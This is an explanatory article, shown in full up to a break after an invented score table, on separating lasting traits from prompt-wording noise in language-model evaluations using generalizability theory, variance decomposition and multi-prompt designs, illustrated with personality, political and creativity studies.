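# Separating traits from prompt noise in language models: variance decomposition and multi-prompt evaluation

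## What a trait claim says and what counts as noise

A trait claim about a language model attributes a lasting tendency to it, such as being agreeable, cautious or left-leaning. Researchers usually support such claims with tests borrowed from psychology and survey research. They give the model questions as text (the prompt), turn its answers into numbers and average them into a score. But the same model often answers differently when a researcher rephrases the question, and sometimes even when nothing has changed. So part of the variation in the scores comes from the tendency and part from the way of measuring it. Variance decomposition is a group of statistical methods for estimating the size of each part. Multi-prompt evaluation, the practice of asking each question in several wordings, supplies the data.

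Educational testers developed the statistics for essays and examiners before language models existed, and the same methods apply to models with little change. The statistics do not determine which variation belongs to the trait. That depends on what the researcher wants to claim about the model, and on a dispute about personality that psychologists have had since the 1960s.

### How a model takes a personality test

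The NEO Five-Factor Inventory is a common questionnaire on the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A human respondent reads each statement and picks one of five options, from strongly disagree to strongly agree. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PTCBENCH*, gave it to four language models and two agent frameworks, programs that give a model further instructions and let it work in steps. They sent each statement separately, and they shuffled the five options because models often pick an option because of its position in the list. They combined the answers into a score out of 60 for each trait. Over five runs under neutral conditions, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini averaged 44.7 for conscientiousness. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 28.0 for neuroticism, the lowest of the six systems.

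Other tests use political statements, dilemmas or open questions. For open questions, a human or model judge has to turn each free-text answer into a number, and the judge's scoring adds more variation.

A model's answers to the same prompt vary even without a judge. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word), and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely word. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely word, so repeats (fresh answers to exactly the same prompt) are nearly identical.

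Many evaluators use temperature zero for this reason, but it doesn't make the score more trustworthy. Repeats can still differ. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) points to the way graphics processors split up calculations and to the batching of requests from different users, both of which slightly alter the arithmetic. The larger problem is that temperature zero hides how close a model was to giving a different answer. If one model puts a probability of 0.51 on "agree" and another puts 0.99 on it, both will answer "agree" every time. But if a word in the question changes, the first model may well switch its answer while the second doesn't, so the uncertainty appears as sensitivity to wording instead of variation between repeats. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating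 AI, counts prompt format among the main causes of unstable rankings even at temperature zero, along with random sampling, disagreement among judges and the choice of test items.

### From one error term to several

Classical test theory, the older statistical account of testing, has one equation: observed score = true score + error. If a tester could repeat the test endlessly, the errors would average out and leave the true score. Brennan explains in *Generalizability Theory* that this error is a single undifferentiated term. A tester who finds a large error can't tell from it whether to add questions or hire more examiners.

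Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser, Harinder Nanda and Nageswari Rajaratnam split that term up in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), the first full treatment of what they named generalizability theory. They used the word "facet" for a condition of measurement that could have been different. For a language model, the usual facets are items (different questions), prompt variants (different presentations of the same question), repeats and judges. Each facet contributes a share of the variance, and so does each interaction, in which the effect of one factor depends on another.

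Brennan's teaching example is a writing test with invented numbers. Several people write essays on several topics, and several raters grade every essay. Real differences between the writers have a variance of 0.25. Some topics are harder for everybody (0.06), and some raters are harsher with everybody (0.02). The largest source of error is the interaction between writers and topics (0.15), because different writers do unusually well on different topics. Writers also do better or worse with particular raters (0.04), and the remaining variance is 0.12. Topics add far more error than raters, so the tester should add more topics rather than more raters.

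The classical formula can also overstate the benefit of adding topics. With three topics and two raters, real differences between writers account for 0.74 of the variance in the averaged scores. The classical formula predicts that doubling the number of topics would raise this share to 0.85. The correct figure is 0.82, because extra topics don't reduce the error from raters' differing opinions of particular writers.

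For language models, the model replaces the writer and items replace the essay topics. Prompt variants add another facet, with its own interactions.

Generalizability theory also replaces the true score with the universe score, which is easier to define. A model's universe score is the average score it would get over all the items, prompt variants and repeats that the researcher would accept as fair instances of the test. It predicts what would happen if somebody ran the test again with other materials of the same kind, without assuming that the model contains a hidden quantity of agreeableness.

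The phrase "would accept" leaves much to the researcher's judgment. In Brennan's example, one investigator admits as raters only college instructors with a doctorate in English, while another cares about how high-school teachers would grade. Neither is mistaken, though the first investigator's results may be of little use to the second. Similarly, one researcher studying models may accept only careful paraphrases in English, while another may want typing errors, translations and the instructions that companies put in front of their chatbots. If both report that a model is cautious, they are reporting averages over different universes, and those averages may differ.

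### Fixed and random facets

The researcher also has to decide whether each facet is random or fixed. A facet is random when the conditions in the study are a sample from a larger set and the conclusion is about that set. It is fixed when the conclusion covers only the conditions in the study, so anyone repeating the study would use the same ones.

Treating a facet as fixed rather than random changes the coefficient, sometimes by a lot. Brennan's writing test, with three topics and two raters, has a coefficient of 0.74 if the topics are random and 0.88 if they are fixed, even though the essays are the same. Fixing the topics moves the variation that arises because different writers do well on different topics from the error to the signal. If only these three topics matter, being good at them is part of what the test measures. But the investigator can then no longer infer anything about how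 the writers would do on a fourth topic. At least one facet must stay random, because with every facet fixed the error would be zero by definition and, as Brennan remarks, "No measurement procedure is that precise!"

A researcher who tests a model with one prompt template has fixed the prompt facet, deliberately or not. "The model is agreeable" then means only "the model is agreeable when asked in this way". Reading the narrower claim as the broader one is an example of what experimental psychologists call the fixed-effect fallacy, which is treating a sample of materials as though it were the whole set. Haase and colleagues find a version of this fallacy in work on prompting, where researchers often take one answer per prompt and attribute the difference between two answers to the prompts. The difference may equally come from random variation between answers to the same prompt, and no later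 analysis can separate the two causes when each prompt has only one answer.

### Why a variance share does not travel

Haase and colleagues collected the repeated answers that such studies lack, and their results also show how easy it is to misread a variance share. In December 2025 they ran each of 12 language models on the same 10 prompts, 100 times per prompt. The task, a standard creativity test, was to list unusual uses for a plastic bottle. Software rated the originality of every idea from 1 to 5. Differences between models accounted for 40.9 percent of the variance in originality, differences between prompts for 36.4 percent, interactions between model and prompt for 12.1 percent, and variation among one model's answers to the same prompt for 10.6 percent.

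Most of that prompt variance comes from differences in instructions rather than rewording, so it does not show that rewording a question matters almost as much as changing the model. The ten prompts were a plain baseline, five prompting strategies and four minor variants. One strategy told the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, and another urged it to "be bold, be weird, be clever". Instructions this different should change the result. Average originality was 3.49 for the baseline and between 3.48 and 3.63 for the minor variants, but 3.81, 3.88 and 3.89 for the three strategies that worked.

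The published averages allow a rough check of the reported shares. Over all ten prompts, the variance of the prompt averages is about 90 percent of the variance of the model averages, which fits those shares. For the same models, task and scoring, but with only the baseline and the four minor variants, the ratio drops to about 15 percent.

Even the 15 percent probably overstates the effect of wording alone. The two minor variants that scored clearly above the baseline, at 3.63 and 3.59, both put more emphasis on inventiveness. The paraphrase asks for ideas "that go beyond typical uses" and the reordered version asks for "inventive, surprising, or resourceful purposes". The other two, a change of format and a version full of typing errors, add no such request and scored 3.51 and 3.48, practically the same as the baseline.

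The shares also depend on the choice of score. When Haase and colleagues counted ideas instead of rating them, the prompts' share fell to 4.2 percent and the share of variation within a model rose to 33.7 percent. None of the prompts had asked for more ideas. The originality score is also an average over all the ideas in an answer, over 150 of them for a typical GPT 5.1 answer, and this averaging removed much of the sampling noise before the analysis. Haase and colleagues tested only one item, the bottle, so they could not estimate how much the results would change with another item, such as a brick. A variance share describes one set of models, items, prompts and scoring rules, and researchers can't assume it holds for a different set.

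### Level, comparison and persona claims

Even after the universe is settled, what counts as signal depends on the claim the researcher wants to make. Three kinds of claim are common in this literature, and the same data can support one but not another.

"This model is cautious" is a level claim. It compares the model's universe score with a reference point, such as the middle of the scale or the average human score, and the signal is the distance between them. Anything that moves the score is noise, including a wording that moves every model by the same amount. In the creativity data, the paraphrased prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 3.50 to 3.71 and GPT 5.1 from 3.62 to 3.80. If the cutoff for calling a model original had been set in advance at 3.6, Claude would have passed only under the paraphrased prompt.

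The signal in a comparison such as "Model A is more cautious than model B" is the difference between the two models' universe scores. A shift that both models share cancels out. GPT 5.1 led Claude by 0.12 points before the paraphrase and by 0.09 after it, so the rewording that undermines the level claim barely affects this comparison. A rewording distorts a comparison when it moves one model much more than the other. Grok 4.1 rose only from 3.52 to 3.58, and went from slightly ahead of Claude under the baseline to 0.13 behind under the paraphrase. Comparisons are still generally safer than level claims. In Brennan's writing test, for example, the standard error, which is the typical distance between an observed and a universe score, is 0.35 for levels and 0.30 for relative standing.

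A persona claim is about the effect of an instruction, for example that telling a model to be cautious makes it more cautious. The signal is the change in score that the instruction produces when everything else, including the items, stays the same. Yu and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to act with high, medium or low extraversion, and it scored 52.5, 34.9 and 20.9. With standard deviations of 3 to 5 points, an effect of that size is hard to attribute to chance. But they built all their prompts from a unified template, so their design would not have revealed it if another way of describing an extravert had produced half the change. The result is also evidence of how well GPT-4o-mini follows instructions of this sort, not of the model's own extraversion.

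### When there is only one model

Many published trait claims are level claims about one model. A study of one model can't show that its measurement is reliable in the technical sense, though researchers sometimes want to claim this. Stanford AIMS Lab defines reliability as the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the things under test, and with only one model there are no such differences. The study can still report an average and a standard error, which are the right evidence for a level claim. The standard error estimates how far the average would move with other items, other wordings and fresh repeats.

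If researchers run the questionnaire a hundred times on the same model and analyse the runs as though they were a hundred people, the resulting reliability coefficient measures how consistently the runs differ from one another. Those differences are sampling noise.

A reliability coefficient does make sense with several models, but it depends on how much those models differ from each other. Twelve nearly identical models would produce a low coefficient even if every score were accurate to two decimal places. The differences between models can also depend on the prompt. Haase and colleagues found that the variance between their twelve models was 0.037 under the baseline prompt and 0.112 under the creative persona, about three times as large. The objects being compared don't have to be models. Brennan mentions studies that compare whole school classes, with the pupils as a facet. If a researcher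 gives one model forty personas, the personas can be the objects compared, and the coefficient then refers to differences between personas as this one model plays them.

A small standard error and a high coefficient both mean that the result would repeat, but a repeatable result can still be wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab compares this to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. A model that tends to choose "agree" whatever the statement would give equally repeatable results, and it could be mistaken for agreeable.

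### Are situations noise?

The list of facets so far leaves out situations. A model may be cautious when a stranger asks about medicines and much less cautious when a programmer asks it to delete files. Should a researcher average over such cases, as over rewordings? Psychologists have argued about the same question in people since 1968, when Walter Mischel attacked the idea that broad traits predict what people do. The evidence showed that a person who is conscientious in one setting is only slightly more likely than others to be conscientious in another.

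Defenders of traits replied that stable differences between people emerge when their behavior is averaged over enough situations. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, grant this but object that averaging discards how each person's behavior changes with the situation. They say it is useful to know that San Francisco is cooler and wetter than Los Angeles, but a meteorologist who studied only such averages would never explain why the weather changes. In their account, people have stable patterns of the form "if A, then she does X; if B, then she does Y", and these patterns are part of personality.

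Their main evidence comes from a summer camp for children aged 7 to 13, where observers recorded each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks. The researchers picked five kinds of situation, including teasing by another child, a warning from an adult and praise from an adult. For each situation, they measured how far a child's behaviour departed from what was normal there, which removed the effects the situation had on all the children alike. If only noise remained, a child's pattern in one half of the observations would not have correlated with the pattern in the other half. The average correlation between the halves was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly, helpful talk. Child 9, for example, was verbally aggressive mainly after warnings from adults, and Child 28 mainly when another child made a friendly approach. The correlations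 are modest, and the one for helpful talk is small, but none is zero. Averaging each child's behaviour over situations would have erased these patterns.

William Fleeson developed a related view, which he and Eranda Jayawickreme call whole trait theory. It defines a trait as a distribution of momentary states, so an extravert is sometimes quiet, but less often than other people. *The Dirichlet Dual Response Model* recounts studies in which Fleeson asked people about their behaviour repeatedly as they went about their lives. He found that both the average and the spread of a person's states are stable characteristics. Two people can therefore give the same answer on a questionnaire but differ a good deal in how they live. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* reviews both theories and finds that they agree that understanding personality requires looking at the situations people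 meet and how they respond.

Mischel and Shoda treat situations as a fixed facet, so a child's way of reacting to each situation counts as signal, as the writers' talent for particular topics did in Brennan's test. Someone who only wants to know which of two models is more cautious overall can treat situations as random and average over them. Both choices are legitimate, but they support different claims.

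Researchers have to separate reactions to situations from measurement error, and estimates of the effect of context often fail to do so. Latent state-trait theory divides each observation into a stable trait, a state that depends on the occasion, and error. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) applied it in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* to 1,667 Reddit users, with three posts from each user in three different forums. GPT-4o, a language model, filled in 26 psychological scales as if it were the author of each post. Only 26 to 28 percent of the variance lay between users. They attribute all of the remaining 72 to 74 percent to state.

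The 72 to 74 percent figure deserves little weight because it contains measurement error along with the states, as two of the researchers acknowledge in a later paper, *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026). The error may be large, because the study used two methods to extract information from the posts, and their results on a given scale correlated at only 0.06 on average. The trait share also looks doubtful. With three posts per user, the users' averages would differ by chance even if all users were alike, and without a correction this alone yields a between-user share of 25 percent. The values for individual scales run from 25 to 31 percent. Harry and colleagues say that chance inflates their estimate, and they treat 26 percent as an upper limit. Some of the variation is surely real, since posts in a forum about suicide scored higher on neuroticism by both methods, but we can't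 tell how much from these data.

In the same study, Harry and colleagues also experimented on the models themselves. They asked three models 127 questions, each time with a description of the user (anxious and vulnerable, say, or driven and assertive) or with no description. Adding any description changed the answers, but the answers hardly depended on which one it was, so the researchers call the models "state-blind". The reported total of 2,667 answers amounts to one per model, question and condition. Without repeats, we can't tell how much answers to the same prompt vary, so the smallest model may have seemed to adapt most only because its answers were more random. If any description shifts the answers, a persona test that compares "be cautious" with no instruction mixes the effect of caution with the effect of having a persona, so a second, unrelated persona is the better control.

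Yu and colleagues varied the model's situation. They told the models that they were in one of six places, such as a bar or an office, or had just gone through one of six life events, and gave the questionnaire before and after. After a divorce, GPT-4o-mini scored 10.3 points lower on extraversion and 11.6 points higher on neuroticism, and Claude Sonnet 4's neuroticism rose by more than 14 points. Yu and colleagues also conclude that the models overreact compared with humans, but the coefficients behind that comparison don't fit the point changes, which are safer to rely on. Claude's coefficient for divorce is 0.071, smaller than its coefficient for having a child, although the text describes a far stronger reaction to divorce.

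Those changes may reflect a stable reaction to bad news, which Mischel and Shoda would count as part of the model's personality. They might instead be role-play, since GPT-4o-mini has never been married and telling it about its divorce works much like instructing it to play a divorced person. The result would then be a persona claim. The changes could also come from the particular phrasing of the scenario. A researcher can test this last possibility by describing the same divorce in several ways, much as the camp researchers compared two sets of observations. For all three kinds of claim, a reaction that appears under every description is a response to the situation, while one that comes and goes with the phrasing is noise.

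It is sometimes hard to tell a rewording from a change of situation. A workable test is whether the change gives a sensible respondent a reason to answer differently. Adding "please" to a question about kitchen knives gives no such reason, so it is a rewording. Adding that the person asking is six years old changes the situation, and a model that becomes more careful in response is showing its caution.

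## Building the set of prompts

A researcher can change several parts of a trait-test prompt without changing the question. One is the task instruction, which explains what to do with the item ("What is your opinion on the following proposition?"). Another is the wording of the item. The item usually comes with a list of answer options, and the researcher can change their order and the letters or numbers that label them. If the model answers the whole questionnaire in one conversation, the order of the items can change too. The prompt may also include surrounding context, such as a company's standing instructions to its chatbot or a larger task in which the question comes up.

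### What to vary

Changing even one word in the task instruction can change a model's scores. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. They wrote ten versions of the opening question and kept everything else constant. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social one when asked how it "perceives" the propositions, and −3.2 and −4.4 when asked to "state" its opinion. That gap is wider than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own chart for 2020. All ten versions put the model in the left-libertarian quarter, so the results support that broad description but not a claim about how far left the model stands.

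Even details as small as option symbols and option order can change how models rank. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *Flaw or Artifact?* that changing the symbols from letters to numbers completely reversed the ranking of four open models on a set of school science questions. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) cites earlier work in which changing the order of the answers moved models by up to eight places on a leaderboard.

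Item order matters only if the model can see its earlier answers. Röttger and colleagues describe a study that ran the Political Compass Test in 100 random orders and got substantially different results from run to run. Researchers can avoid the problem by sending each item in a fresh conversation, as Yu and colleagues did, but then they can't study how answers within one session relate to each other. Libovický (2026) wanted to study this in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, so he put 143 survey questions to each model in a single conversation.

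Context needs more care, because changing it often changes the situation. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) gave GPT 5.4 mini prompts that played down the urgency of climate change. On a scale from −2 (entirely for urgent action) to +2 (entirely against), its answers averaged 1.00 when the user wanted help writing a text and −0.02 when the user wanted information. A one-sided answer is reasonable when the user asks for a one-sided speech. The kind of task therefore belongs in the design as a separate facet. Mixing it with the rewordings would make the prompt noise look larger than it is.

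Few studies can vary every part of a prompt, so the researcher chooses what to vary first based on the claim being tested. If the claim is supposed to hold for any reasonable phrasing, the phrasing has to vary. The researcher can keep the other parts fixed and state in the report that they were fixed.

### Where the variants come from

The easiest source of prompts is earlier studies, and reusing their prompts makes results comparable. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) included the instruction "Please respond to the provided statement" largely because an earlier study had used something very similar. Researchers can also write variants themselves. One study that Röttger and colleagues review tested five handmade versions of the Political Compass Test, including one in more formal language and one with negated propositions. GPT-3.5 looked considerably more centrist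 on the negated version.

Writing hundreds of variants by hand is slow, so many researchers ask a language model for paraphrases, but one model's paraphrases may resemble each other. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to paraphrase test questions without further guidance, then used software to sort the results by type. Most were more formal than the original or swapped in synonyms. Few switched between active and passive voice, and hardly any changed a preposition. The software made many sorting mistakes, so these proportions are rough.

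This similarity leads to an underestimate because prompt variance measures only the spread of scores across the variants in the study. Suppose a model is more cautious with people who write in slang than with people who write formally. If all ten paraphrases are formal, its score will barely change, and the researcher will conclude that wording hardly matters. In Messing's study of safety ratings, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the variants, and prompt wording accounted for only 4 percent of the variance. Messing treats his estimates of prompt variance as a lower bound for this reason.

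Using a second model to paraphrase the prompts partly checks whether the results depend on the paraphraser. When Faulborn and colleagues replaced GPT-4's rewordings with ones from Llama 3.1 405B, the political scores of five of the tested models moved by less than 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. This is reassuring, but both paraphrasers may favour the same polished English. Models can also write more varied prompts. For a reading test, Hua and colleagues used GPT-4o to write templates in the style of a quiz show, a court record and a transmission from a galactic archive.

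Real user messages have the variety that paraphrases lack, but researchers can't choose what is in them. Chalkidis searched public chat logs for messages on six political topics. On immigration, he found 52 that leaned towards restriction and only 12 that leaned the other way. On Iran's conflict with the United States and Israel, which began after most of the logs ended, he found four messages in all. Only seven of his 54 combinations of topic, task and user's stance had more than 50 messages.

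He therefore compared two ways of constructing prompts. The first inserted short phrases into templates taken from real messages, such as "What is your opinion on [X]?" In the second, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote complete prompts from detailed instructions and real examples. Each method produced 2,700 prompts. Three people ranked Claude's prompts as about as likely to come from a real user as genuine prompts, and the template prompts as less likely, though their rankings agreed only weakly.

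On prompts meant to be neutral, GPT 5.4 mini's answers were on average 0.48 points from the middle of the scale with templates and 0.07 with generated prompts. On requests for information about climate change, the averages were −1.63 and −0.39. Chalkidis attributes the gap to the phrase inserted into the template. "The climate change and the appropriate policy response" presupposes that a response is appropriate, and he had already discarded a more suggestive phrase that mentioned severity. Climate change and the war in Ukraine accounted for 85 percent of the total gap on neutral prompts, so the method made little difference for several of the other topics.

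Adding templates would not have fixed this, because averaging over many templates evens out the peculiarities of each sentence frame but doesn't remove a slanted phrase that appears in all of them. The study shows that the methods disagree, but it doesn't prove that the generated prompts are right, because nobody knows the model's correct score. One model wrote all the generated prompts, so they may share a slant of their own.

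### Checking the variants

The effects of bad paraphrases can be mistaken for prompt sensitivity, so researchers have to check the variants before using them. Chataigner and colleagues require each paraphrase to make only the intended change, keep the meaning, and be something a real user might plausibly write. They had people judge 4,452 paraphrases, and fewer than four in ten of the models' attempts to switch a sentence between active and passive voice passed. By contrast, a member of Faulborn's team read all 178 of GPT-4's rewordings and reversals and found only two failures, but that check was less strict because it allowed any change of wording.

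Software can do part of the checking. Chataigner and colleagues used grammar tagging for the first criterion, a similarity score for the second, and a comparison of how well a small language model predicts the paraphrase and the original for the third. These filters worked well for formal style and prepositions, but for changes of voice, people had rejected 57 percent of the paraphrases that the filters accepted. When no paraphrase passed, they kept the original sentence, which pulls the measured effect of that paraphrase type towards zero.

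A similarity score also tends to miss a slight slant, such as the extra push for inventiveness in Haase and colleagues' paraphrased prompt. Readers who don't know a prompt's purpose can help catch it. Chalkidis had two people label which side, if any, each prompt favored, and compared their labels with the intended ones. Agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.97 for the generated prompts and 0.69 for the templates. The readers often thought a template favored a side when he had meant it to be neutral.

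### Crossed and nested designs

The next step after choosing good variants is to decide which items get which ones. A crossed design uses every variant with every item, while a nested design gives each item its own variants. The grid shows both designs for three items.

| Design | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | openings A, B, C | openings A, B, C | openings A, B, C |
| Nested | paraphrases 1a, 1b, 1c | paraphrases 2a, 2b, 2c | paraphrases 3a, 3b, 3c |

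Task instructions are easy to cross with items, since the same instruction can precede any item. Paraphrases of an item are nested within it, since each one rewords only that item. The shared "b" in paraphrases 1b and 2b is only a label and doesn't mean that the two were reworded in the same way.

The crossed design can separate two effects of wording. Opening B might move the answers to every item to the left, which is a main effect of the prompt. Adding items won't remove this effect, because it shifts them all the same way. Opening B might instead move item 1 to the left and item 2 to the right, which is an interaction between item and prompt and tends to cancel out as items are added. The nested design merges the two effects into a single term, so researchers can't tell whether a phrasing shifts the whole test. With either design, researchers should give every model the same prompts,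 because otherwise differences between prompts will look like differences between models.

Chataigner and colleagues define paraphrases by type, which is a compromise. If every item has a formal version and a version with synonyms, "formal" becomes a condition that is crossed with items, even though the sentences differ. Their results also show that an average over types can hide opposing effects. On a benchmark that tests whether models fall back on social stereotypes, paraphrasing changed the accuracy of Llama-3-8B by only −0.12 percent overall, but formal style raised it by 1.92 percent and synonyms lowered it by 1.6 percent. These changes are relative to an accuracy of 41 percent, so each is less than one percentage point.

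The shifts were larger within parts of the benchmark. For Gemma 3 12B, a change of voice lowered accuracy by 7.34 percent on questions about disability and raised it by 3.1 percent on questions about sexual orientation. With unguided paraphrases, the changes were −3.49 and +0.22 percent. Some shifts were larger still on a second, general-knowledge benchmark, but many had no consistent direction across questions and may be partly due to chance. Labeling each variant by type at least allows researchers to look for such patterns.

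Changing several components of the prompt together causes a similar problem, because their effects can't be separated. Hua and colleagues used twelve templates for their multiple-choice tests. Eight label the options with letters and four with numbers. Five of the eight lettered templates also tell the model exactly how to phrase its answer ("I have chosen option..."), and none of the numbered ones do. If the numbered templates gave lower scores, the symbols or the missing instruction might be responsible. This didn't matter to Hua and colleagues, who only wanted to know how much scores vary over a mixture of templates. But finding out which component matters requires varying the components independently. For example, combining two instructions, two sets of symbols and two option orders in every possible way gives eight prompts. Comparing the four prompts that use one version of a component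 with the four that use the other isolates that component's effect.

### Why each prompt needs repeats

Haase and colleagues warned that with only one answer per prompt, researchers can't tell an effect of wording from random variation. They also can't tell the interaction between model, item and opening from random variation. Collecting ten answers to each prompt lets them do both. If a model agrees with a statement ten times under opening A and never under opening B, the wording has changed its answer, but six agreements under A and four under B could easily be chance.

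Messing had language models judge whether chatbot answers were safe. He ran every combination of 141 items, five prompt variants, three temperatures and three judges eight times, for 50,760 judgments in total. Earlier studies of values and opinions used far fewer repeats. Of the 25 that Libovický lists, seven sampled one answer per question.

Röttger and colleagues collected one answer per prompt at temperature zero. Across the ten openings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral 7B did so on 14. These data aren't enough to tell whether the rewording reversed a firm answer or tipped a model that was almost evenly split. The contradictions were concentrated in a subset of the propositions, as one would expect if the models were almost evenly split on some propositions and firm on others.

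### The answer format

The researcher also has to choose how the model answers and how to turn the answer into a number. One method is to compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the option symbols as its next word and take the option with the highest. This requires no sampling, but it assumes that the model would start its answer with one of the symbols. A second method is to make the model name one option and extract it from the text with a simple rule. A third is to let the model answer freely and have a judge score the answer.

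Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring. If one template leads the model to write "fifty years" and another "50 years", a rule that matches words will score the two differently although the answer is the same. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve templates each, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each answer matched the correct one. When they scored Gemma 2 by option probabilities on the science questions, its accuracy ranged from 0.25, the level expected from guessing among four options, to 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. The average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

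The cause seems to be bad scoring rather than the lack of a judge. On a mathematics benchmark, where the scoring rule recognises equivalent expressions, rankings were as stable with the rule as with the judge (both 0.96). Three students also checked the judge by hand, and their verdicts largely matched the judge's.

In the same hand check, the answers to 27 percent of the questions were still right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48 percent. The averages stayed steady because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Such interactions between item and prompt tend to cancel over a long test, but they have less opportunity to do so on a personality scale with a dozen items per trait. The rankings of the four open models on GPQA also remained unstable, with an average correlation of 0.50 even when the judge was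 used.

All six benchmarks have correct answers, so the judge only had to compare each response with a key, whereas a judge of caution or political leaning must interpret the response. Röttger and colleagues' study is therefore the better guide for trait claims, though its models date from 2023 and early 2024. Ten of the twelve earlier studies they reviewed had pushed models to pick one of the Political Compass Test's four options, none of which is neutral. When Röttger and colleagues removed that push, no model picked a single option for more than 76 percent of the propositions, and Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never did. In a sample of 100 responses that didn't pick a single option, only six were outright refusals, and 63 gave arguments for both sides, which a forced choice would have replaced with a one-sided answer.

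How the prompt forced a choice also mattered. The four versions tested ranged from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. Llama 2 models complied with the plain instruction but not when the prompt included threats, and GPT-4 almost never complied.

Finally, they asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to argue a clear position in free text, for instance in a blog post, and had GPT-4 classify the result. GPT-4's labels matched human labels in at least 99 percent of a sample of 200. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition. This suggests that the multiple-choice format encourages agreement, a response bias that could be mistaken for an opinion. But the free-text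 prompts also introduced a situation, the blog post or podcast, so the answer format may not be the only cause.

These data also allow a rough test of the argument about rigid scoring on questions without correct answers. When the models answered in free text and an accurate judge scored the answers, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 13 propositions instead of 23, and Mistral on 10 instead of 14. Dropping the multiple-choice format therefore removed less than half of the instability. Even this improvement may be partly spurious, because both models disagreed with most propositions in free text, which leaves less room for contradiction.

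Researchers also have to choose whether to let a model reason before it answers, and this choice interacts with sampling. Libovický compared models' answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey, with the average answers of Americans. When a Mistral 7B model reasoned first and he sampled its answers, the mean squared difference was 0.022, similar to the difference between two Western countries. When it reasoned first at temperature zero, the difference was 0.188, more than twice the largest he reports between any two countries. Depending on which setup they used, a researcher could have concluded that the model's answers were typically Western or unlike those of any country in the comparison.

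### A worked example: 88,110 political answers

Faulborn and colleagues combined most of these choices in one crossed design. They took 89 statements from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey and labelled each as left or right, and as economic or cultural. Each statement appeared in three versions: the original, a rewording, and a reversal that expresses the opposite political view. They paired every version with each of ten prefixes, including plain requests for an opinion, emotional appeals, a request for a rating from 1 to 5, and an empty one. Eleven models answered every prompt three times, giving 88,110 answers.

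To score a model, they subtracted the share of statements it disagreed with from the share it agreed with, separately for each side. They then subtracted the left result from the right one and halved the difference, which gives a score from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A model that agreed with everything would score 0, which is one reason to include reversed statements.

No model was clearly on the right. With most prefixes, instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, were to the left of their base models. GPT-4 was close to the centre and GPT-3.5 was well to the left. However, the prefix could decide the result for a base model. Llama 2 7B leaned moderately left after "Give your opinion on the provided statement" and strongly right after "Please respond to the provided statement", so a study with a single prefix could have reported either result.

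Some of the ten prefixes change the question rather than just reword it. A sensible person might respond differently to "Decide on the truthfulness of this statement" and "Give your opinion". Some of the reversed statements are also not exact opposites of the originals. One original supports a strong leader who ignores parliament, while its reversal praises a democratic leader who is "accountable to the people through elections", which many people would endorse whatever their politics. Part of the spread across prompts is therefore a reasonable response to different questions.

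The scoring also removed about a third of the answers. The researchers trained a classifier on 1,320 hand-labelled answers to sort responses into agreement, disagreement, neutral and unrelated, and dropped every answer on which its confidence was below 0.9. On the test set, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.93 (a measure that combines false and missed labels, with 1 as perfect), but the published breakdown covers only 182 of the 264 test answers, apparently those above the cutoff. If hedged answers are harder to classify, the cutoff removes more of them and makes the models look more opinionated than they are.

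Base models lost more answers than the other models because they often wrote unclear or unrelated text, so their confidence intervals are much wider. Their differences from one prefix to another are therefore less certain than the plain averages suggest. The lost answers also leave gaps in the crossed design for the models that seemed most sensitive to the prompt.

The prefix that asked for a rating gave a score far from the average of the other prefixes for eight of the eleven models, in no consistent direction. It moved Falcon 7B Instruct to the right and the chat version of Llama 2 13B to the left. Faulborn and colleagues conclude that ratings don't recover a model's typical answer. But they used a fixed rule to convert the ratings to agreement or disagreement and the classifier to score the free-text answers, so some of the difference may come from the scoring.

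## Estimating the variance components

A crossed study produces a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each prompt variant. To estimate the variance components, a researcher works out how much of the variation in the scores comes from the models, how much from the variants and how much from neither. For a small table, this takes a few lines of arithmetic.

### A calculation by hand

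This table shows invented scores for three models on a test of caution under four prompt variants. Each score is a model's average over the test's items, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Variant 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.90 |
| B | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.40 |
| C | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.20 |
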